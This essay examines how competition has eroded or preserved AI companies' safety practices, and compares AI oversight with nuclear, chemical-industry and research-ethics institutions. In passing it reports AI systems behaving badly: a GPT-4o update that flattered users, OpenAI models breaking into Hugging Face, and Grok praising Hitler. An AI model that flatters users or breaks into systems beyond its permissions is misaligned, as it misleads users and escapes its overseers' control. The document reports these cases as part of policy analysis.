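Testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in 2023. The Financial Times reported that by April 2025 some testers were getting only days with new models, including less than a week with o3, OpenAI's next release. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. Former staff also complained that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

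OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible, since a computer can run thousands of standard tests overnight, and a shorter test period isn't necessarily worse. But experts still need time to find problems that nobody has written a test for. Automated tests had failed to catch the flattery in the GPT-4o update released that month.

The effects of staff cuts take longer to appear. Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank while executives were pressing to ship new models, and people who might have spotted the next problem early moved to other work. A company can restore longer tests for its next model much faster than it can rebuild a team.

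### Thresholds that depend on competitors

OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework a few days after the Financial Times report. The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

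The argument for this clause is that OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding something that criminals can get elsewhere. But the least careful developer could lower everyone's standards, especially if other companies adopt similar clauses. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had first published in 2023.

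| Version | Main promise | Allowance for competitors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever safety measures fell behind | Only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly |
| October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Might lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
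| February 2026 | To publish regular risk reports and a safety roadmap, and to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts | Would "delay" development if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant |

Anthropic described the aims in its new roadmap as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than hard commitments. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also argued that tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments had not acted as it had hoped, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone.

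Some of these reasons are good. A rule that forces a company to stop gives its staff a strong incentive to conclude that a model is just below the threshold. A company that expects to break a promise is also more honest if it says so in advance. But the old policy was valuable mainly because it required Anthropic to stop even when stopping was expensive, and the new one removed that obligation in the situation where Anthropic would be most tempted to continue.

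Anthropic published the revision during its dispute with the Pentagon, though a source told CNN that the two were unrelated. The change shows that a framework can last for years and still lose its central obligation. It isn't evidence that structures created after incidents are especially fragile, because no embarrassing failure at Anthropic had led to the original promise.

### When a release gate pays for itself

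A small calculation shows how competition can change a company's decision. The figures are only an illustration. Suppose that a release gate costs a company $60 million by delaying a product, but lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss from an incident by 10 percentage points. On average the gate saves $100 million, so it pays for itself. In general, it pays when:

Reduction in the chance of an incident × loss from the incident > cost of delay

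| Situation | Average saving | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 million | $60 million | +$40 million |
| Public attention fades, which halves the loss | $50 million | $60 million | −$10 million |
| Competition doubles the cost of delay | $100 million | $120 million | −$20 million |
| Competition, plus a $1 billion legal penalty | $200 million | $120 million | +$80 million |
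| Competition and the legal penalty, after attention fades | $150 million | $120 million | +$30 million |

Competition or fading public attention is enough on its own to make the gate a bad investment. A legal penalty makes the gate worthwhile again, and the penalty still works after the public loses interest, as long as the regulator stays interested.

The penalty also has to be reasonably likely. At the doubled cost of delay, the gate saves the company money only if it expects a penalty after at least one incident in five. A large maximum fine that regulators rarely impose would not change the decision.

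The calculation may also explain why companies shorten tests more often than they abolish them. In the competitive case, halving the delay would cut its cost to $60 million. If the shorter check still provided 7 of the 10 percentage points of protection, it would save $70 million and pay for itself, whereas the full check would not.

Most importantly, the calculation omits harm to everyone outside the company. The public's losses from an incident may far exceed the company's, and a company can't pay more than it owns. For this reason, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that liability for damage is vital but isn't enough by itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agrees that companies need both liability and regulation.

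The sum also assumes that somebody knows how much the gate lowers the chance of an incident. In practice nobody does, so a manager who wants to launch can always argue that the real figure is five points rather than ten. The same manager may get a bonus for the launch and have another job by the time anything goes wrong. On the other hand, the sum leaves out benefits of the gate such as a more reliable product and customers' trust.

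### Competing on safety

Competition can also protect safety structures when companies compete for trust. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

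This is Amodei's account, and it flatters his company, but some evidence supports it. OpenAI promised access to outside evaluators just after Anthropic did, and paying customers would have noticed the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's success pushes other companies to build more powerful AI faster as well as to copy its safety practices. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes this but thinks it works less well.

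Anthropic's delay of its next model is harder to explain if competition simply destroys safeguards. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining the model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Pretraining is the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

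The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though its forecasters thought this slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic did not stop its other research, so much of the work towards more capable models could continue.

The forecasters were more impressed by an experiment Anthropic announced at the same time. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. They estimate that if Anthropic kept doing this throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

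Both sides could be right, because a delay that hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives can still lose a company customers. That lost business is what matters for judging whether a safeguard can survive competition, but it is hard to verify from outside. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining other models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause.

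Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. An incident at another company may still have influenced the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had given two reasons for slowing down in September. One was that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and he urged every leading AI company to act as if this had happened to them. The other was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could have led Anthropic to the same decision without any scandal.

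Anthropic voluntarily delayed a model nine months after dropping its broader promise to pause, which also suggests that written promises are an imperfect guide to what a company will do. Its leaders were evidently still willing to act alone, but they had kept the freedom to decide when.

### Proposals for shared limits

If every competitor has to wait, none loses ground to the others. In the calculation above, sharing the delay could bring its cost back towards $60 million, or lower if customers had nowhere else to go. Common limits could therefore serve both safety and the interests of the companies that call for them.

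Anthropic argued for acting together, saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that was missing (quoted at second hand in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI was making a similar case, saying that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" given the stakes (quoted in Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

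There had been an apparent lull that summer without any formal agreement. In August, Siegler (2026) compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later. In their later proposals, the two companies tried to make such restraint more dependable.

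| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What companies would share | Safety standards and limits on the speed of progress | Limits on how capable AI may become relative to people |
| When they could go further | After taking enough time to make models safe, with outside evaluators confirming it | After showing that safeguards are sufficient for the next level |
| Specific mechanism | A waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a much more capable model can help build its successors | Thresholds based on a common measure called perplexity |
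| Who would enforce it | Governments, through legislation | Not specified |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. For a passage of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the formula is:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p for every token)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a common measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

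Perplexity is appealing because companies could use it to compare very different models on one scale. But predicting text well doesn't necessarily mean a model can break into a computer. Companies could also use reinforcement learning to make a model more capable without improving its perplexity, so a limit on perplexity might push them to do more of it.

OpenAI's plan also lacks what would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI cited the "real competitive cost" of its training pause as a reason for common rules, but rules without penalties would leave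 most of that disadvantage in place.

Anthropic's version has more detail, but Karpf (2026) raises a similar objection to it in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Amodei compared outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

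Checking a shared limit would require access that companies have so far been reluctant to give. METR estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October 2026, but Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Lifland's group prefers a limit on the computing power used for AI research over capability thresholds, but enforcing that limit would require this information.

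Competitors that agree to delay their products may also break antitrust law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.

The usual objection to a slowdown limited to American companies is competition from China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can slow down anyway because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, a bigger advantage than a few months' lead in research. Lifland agrees that companies should slow down but thinks the risk will stay high without an agreement with China, because making very advanced AI safe could take many years.

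Legislation would answer Karpf's objection more directly than another agreement among companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California unveiled proposals in November 2026 for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. In Congress, Representative Trahan released an updated bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum national rules and treat AI that improves itself as a source of catastrophic risk. A company bound by a state law might still have to compete with others that aren't, but it could no longer choose to ignore the rule.

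### How much competition explains

Competition is a convenient explanation for executives to give when they weaken or cut a safety structure, because it makes the decision look forced. It is most convincing when evidence beyond their own statements supports it, and several of the losses have better explanations.

| Loss | Evidence that competition caused it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Google reviewers' influence over Bard | Strong: emergency measures began within weeks of ChatGPT's release | Google treated Bard as an experiment |
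| OpenAI's long test periods | Moderate: testers blamed the pressure to release | More automated testing |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Strong: the company named competitors as a reason | Weak regulation and unclear tests |
| Microsoft's ethics and society team | Moderate: executives wanted new models shipped quickly | Company-wide layoffs |
| Meta's Responsible Innovation team | Weak: closed before ChatGPT came out | Cost-cutting and reorganisation |
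| Twitter's machine-learning ethics team | Very weak | A new owner who dismissed about half the staff |

Companies in the same race have behaved very differently, so their leaders' choices must matter as well as competition. Microsoft expanded its review office even as it closed its ethics team. xAI launched Grok 4 the day after its chatbot praised Hitler, while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

A company's competitive position may explain some of the difference. Google rushed Bard when it feared it was losing its main business. OpenAI already had a strong model on sale when it shelved the next one. Anthropic announced its delay soon after its AI had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and after investors had valued the company at $1.3 trillion. Companies may be more willing to accept a delay when they are in a strong competitive position, but there are too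 few cases to be confident.

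## How other industries turned accidents into institutions

The competition that began with ChatGPT is only four years old, too short to show what lasts. Nuclear power, the chemical industry and medical research all set up safety institutions decades ago, after a famous disaster or scandal. These institutions all still exist, but they differ greatly in what they have changed.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

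In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident is not known to have killed anyone, but it badly frightened the public. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its members' plants.

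*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the standard history, draws on well over 100 interviews and describes safety practices before the accident as appalling. Its title echoes a remark by INPO's founding chairman: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." Another accident anywhere could have ruined every company that owned a reactor.

*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) gives the fullest short account of how INPO works. The commission was looking for a model for the oil industry. INPO inspected each site every two years. Each inspection took a team of about 20 people five to six weeks, including two weeks at the plant. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. The team watched operators at work and in simulators, and wrote its reports without a checklist so that plants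 would not just tick boxes.

INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president reads out all the grades to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. Anyone whose plant got a 4 must explain it on the spot. A plant that gets a 5 shuts down, which last happened in the late 1980s. At dinner afterwards, INPO publicly congratulates only the plants that got a 1.

Poor grades from INPO mean higher insurance premiums as well as embarrassment in front of colleagues, because the industry's mutual insurer can look at the grades and charges well-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover; no utility had tried to leave by 2011.

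A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also backs INPO. INPO keeps its grades secret from the public but tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. In the 1980s INPO's inspectors repeatedly criticised Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees slept on the job. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs. INPO used its power against a member's commercial interest much more clearly than any AI company's advisory board has.

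INPO's members fund it according to how many reactors they own. Its budget was $99 million in 2010. It matches industry salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. In January 2026, it had about 300 staff and 60 people on loan (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

The evidence that INPO worked is good but not conclusive. Since the 1980s, American plants have had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and workers' exposure to radiation has fallen. But every utility joined, so there are no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists have questioned whether inspectors can be impartial when the industry pays them. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor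 vessel, which neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed.

INPO's standards are also less of a commercial burden than they sound, because a plant that runs safely usually runs more of the time and so earns more. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*) that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

Several reactor start-ups have hesitated to join INPO. In April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's supplier programme. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho it was "too early" to commit. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join as a member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

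The NRC's staff have proposed cutting direct inspection hours by 38 percent, according to Nuclear News' *Power & Operations*. The NRC's chair has justified plans to inspect less by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is circular if the culture depends partly on the NRC.

### The chemical industry after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the main American trade association adopted it in 1989. Members had to follow six codes with more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to talking to neighbours.

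The codes required companies to reduce waste but didn't specify by how much. Members assessed their own progress and sent the trade association a report signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a member, but ten years later it had never expelled one for breaking the codes. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

The best-known test is by King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 in 1996. Some chemicals are much more dangerous than others, so the researchers weighted each one by its "reportable quantity", the size of an accidental spill that companies must report:

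Weighted emissions = the sum of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity) for every chemical

A pound of arsenic, with a reportable quantity of one pound, therefore counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant with what they would expect from its size and type:

Relative emissions = weighted emissions − expected emissions for a plant of that size in that part of the industry

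Members polluted more than similar non-members to begin with, and they did not improve any faster. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the safer conclusion is that membership didn't help. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so looking only at members' progress would have been misleading.

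King and Lenox thought that some companies had joined for the reputation without doing the work, much as the idea of decoupling would predict. They suggested that INPO had done better because it had fewer members, its members competed less with each other, and the NRC could punish them.

Later studies found mixed results. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. But *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that members had fewer accidents. The main estimate was a reduction of 69 percent, or about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, although another method gave a reduction of less than one. Accidents had caused the scandal, and they also damage a company's property,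 so members may have tried harder to prevent them than to cut pollution.

Responsible Care helped the chemical industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured how 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other companies with plants in the same line of business. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost these companies about 0.3 percent of their value. After Bhopal the figure rose to 1.1 percent, and after Responsible Care began it was negligible. Barnett and King think the programme reassured people by giving them more information about members' plants. The programme may also have removed much of the industry's reason to do anything more demanding.

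### What outside certification changed

The obvious remedy was certification by an outside auditor, which Responsible Care required of every member from 2005. By October 2002 it had already replaced its codes with a new management system and added outside checks on security, a programme executive told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, for the Tuck School of Business, that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's study with a direct role in improving the programme.

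*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that third-party certification had no discernible effect on emissions. It compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

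One likely reason is that an auditor can certify that a company has a system for managing pollution without requiring the company to pollute less. Certification also doesn't help much if failing it has few consequences. The programme itself has lasted. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. It gives no figure for non-members.

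### Research ethics boards after Tuskegee

In July 1972 the Associated Press revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent 40 years watching syphilis progress in about 400 Black men in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. Researchers had not told the men what disease they had and kept them from getting penicillin after it became the standard treatment. A panel of experts had reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue.

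Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. It required institutions that wanted federal health money for research on people to have an institutional review board (IRB). Other federal agencies later adopted similar rules. A board has at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone from outside the institution. It can reject a study, demand changes or stop a study already under way, and the institution's leaders can't overrule a rejection.

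Before the Tuskegee scandal, the Public Health Service already required a committee to review the research it funded, a policy it adopted in 1966 after earlier abuses. The scandal turned this one agency's policy into law, which made it much harder for a later administration to drop.

The boards have lasted because research institutions need federal money. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study, the government suspended almost all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins University. It lifted most of the suspension within days, but every other university could see that it might lose funding if its board was badly run. Drug companies also need the boards, because regulators require board approval for trials, whoever pays for them. Universities mostly fund their own boards, while commercial boards charge for each review.

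There is little evidence on how well the boards protect people. A study like Tuskegee would now be very hard to get approved, but that is also partly due to changes in medical training, the law and public attitudes. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that regulators inspected few boards and had no good measure of their effectiveness. Its investigators had earlier sent an invented study of a fake surgical gel to three commercial boards. Two rejected it, and the third approved it.

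Researchers' usual complaint is that the boards have become bureaucratic, spending too long on harmless surveys and the wording of consent forms, partly to protect the institution from blame. In 2007 federal officials objected to a study of a simple checklist that was preventing deadly infections in Michigan hospitals, because the study had not gone through full review. Later rules exempted more low-risk research. The complaint is fair, but researchers make it because they have to follow the boards' decisions, and most AI ethics teams have no such power over product managers.

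The legal duty also has a large gap, because it mostly does not cover companies that use their own money to test ordinary products on the public. In 2014 Facebook and academics at Cornell University published an experiment that had changed what nearly 700,000 users saw in order to study their emotions. Cornell decided its board did not need to review the work, because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

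### How caution fades

Companies can forget a lesson even when the institution meant to preserve it survives. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) starts with the example of NASA, which lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The paper argues that a serious error pushes an organisation toward safety and away from efficiency or innovation, and that as the memory fades, the organisation returns to those other goals, which eventually leads to another error.

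A study examined 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, such as having to withdraw an unsafe drug. Afterwards, these 48 companies applied for fewer patents, tested their drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials, but the effect later weakened. UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) lists staff turnover, reorganisations, new leaders, pressure from investors and long periods without a serious error among the causes of this weakening. Most of these conditions are now common at AI companies.

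Patents and articles are only rough measures of what managers care about. The finding also conflicts somewhat with Madsen and Desai's view that rocket makers are slow to forget the lessons of failure. But the law went on requiring clinical trials while the drug companies' caution faded, and a legal duty like this sets a minimum standard even when people forget why it was introduced.

Voluntary industry bodies have no such minimum. After the Exxon Valdez tanker spill in 1989, oil companies promised to fund cleanup research, partly through a new nonprofit. The oil spill commission found that these commitments were "soon forgotten as memories dimmed".

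### How far the comparison holds

The nuclear and chemical cases suggest that the deadliest disasters don't always produce the strongest institutions. Three Mile Island, with no known deaths, led to INPO, while Bhopal led to a programme with almost no penalties. The threat to American companies probably mattered more than the death toll. Utilities could imagine losing their reactors, whereas American chemical companies mainly faced a worse reputation and stricter rules. An AI incident may therefore not need to kill anyone to have a lasting effect, but it would have to threaten companies' ability to operate, which embarrassment alone rarely does.

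The speed of AI development is a more serious difference. American nuclear plants stay in one place for decades and use a small number of designs. An inspector who came every two years would have missed most chatbots entirely, from release to retirement. OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than 11 weeks. However, INPO mostly inspects how people run a plant, and those habits change more slowly than the technology. Inspectors could examine how an AI company handles alerts or decides on a launch, whichever model it is working on.

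Rivalry may be the hardest problem. Utilities in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. AI companies compete directly and guard their methods. After Deepwater Horizon, oil companies also raised concerns about trade secrets, and they feared that joint safety rules would break antitrust law.

It is also unclear how much one AI company's failure hurts the others. A customer who dislikes Grok can switch to Claude, which rewards a competitor. But Dario Amodei urged every leading company to treat the break-in at Hugging Face as its own, which is close to what INPO's founding chairman said about reactors. Once more AI companies sell shares to the public, researchers could repeat Barnett and King's test to see whether investors expect one company's failure to hurt the others.

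### What AI companies have in 2026

| Condition | INPO | Responsible Care | Research ethics boards | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert inspection | Yes, by staff and people from other plants | Outside auditors since 2005 | Yes, with at least one outside member | Partly, under short agreements that each company negotiates |
| A serious cost for failing | Higher insurance premiums, pressure from peers and the NRC | Very little | The study can't go ahead, and the institution may lose federal money | Usually bad publicity, and sometimes a fine or lawsuit |
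| Secure funding | Fees from every plant operator | Trade association members pay | Institutions' budgets and review fees | No, companies can cut it |
| Shared interest in preventing failures | Strong | Strong after Bhopal, then weaker | Fairly strong within each institution | Uncertain |

AI companies come closest to matching these other industries in how they could be inspected. There are only a few leading developers, just as there were only 26 nuclear utilities in 2011, and groups such as METR and Apollo Research have the skills to examine them. But the developers decide whether to give these groups access. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the nearest thing to an industry body, in 2023 to share research and good practice, not to grade its members.

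A trade association would be a poor home for inspectors. The oil spill commission insisted that a new safety body for oil companies be separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because the institute also lobbied against regulation. The industry nevertheless founded its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

The biggest gap is that AI companies face no serious consequence for failing an inspection. No leading AI company is known to need a good grade from outside inspectors to buy insurance or release a model. AI incident-reporting laws give governments some information and the power to fine, but California's maximum fine is small for companies with billions in revenue.

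The federal government could require AI companies to accept independent inspectors as a condition of winning contracts, without founding a new agency. It already requires universities to accept ethics boards in return for research money. In its dispute with Anthropic, however, the Pentagon used the government's buying power to press for fewer safeguards.
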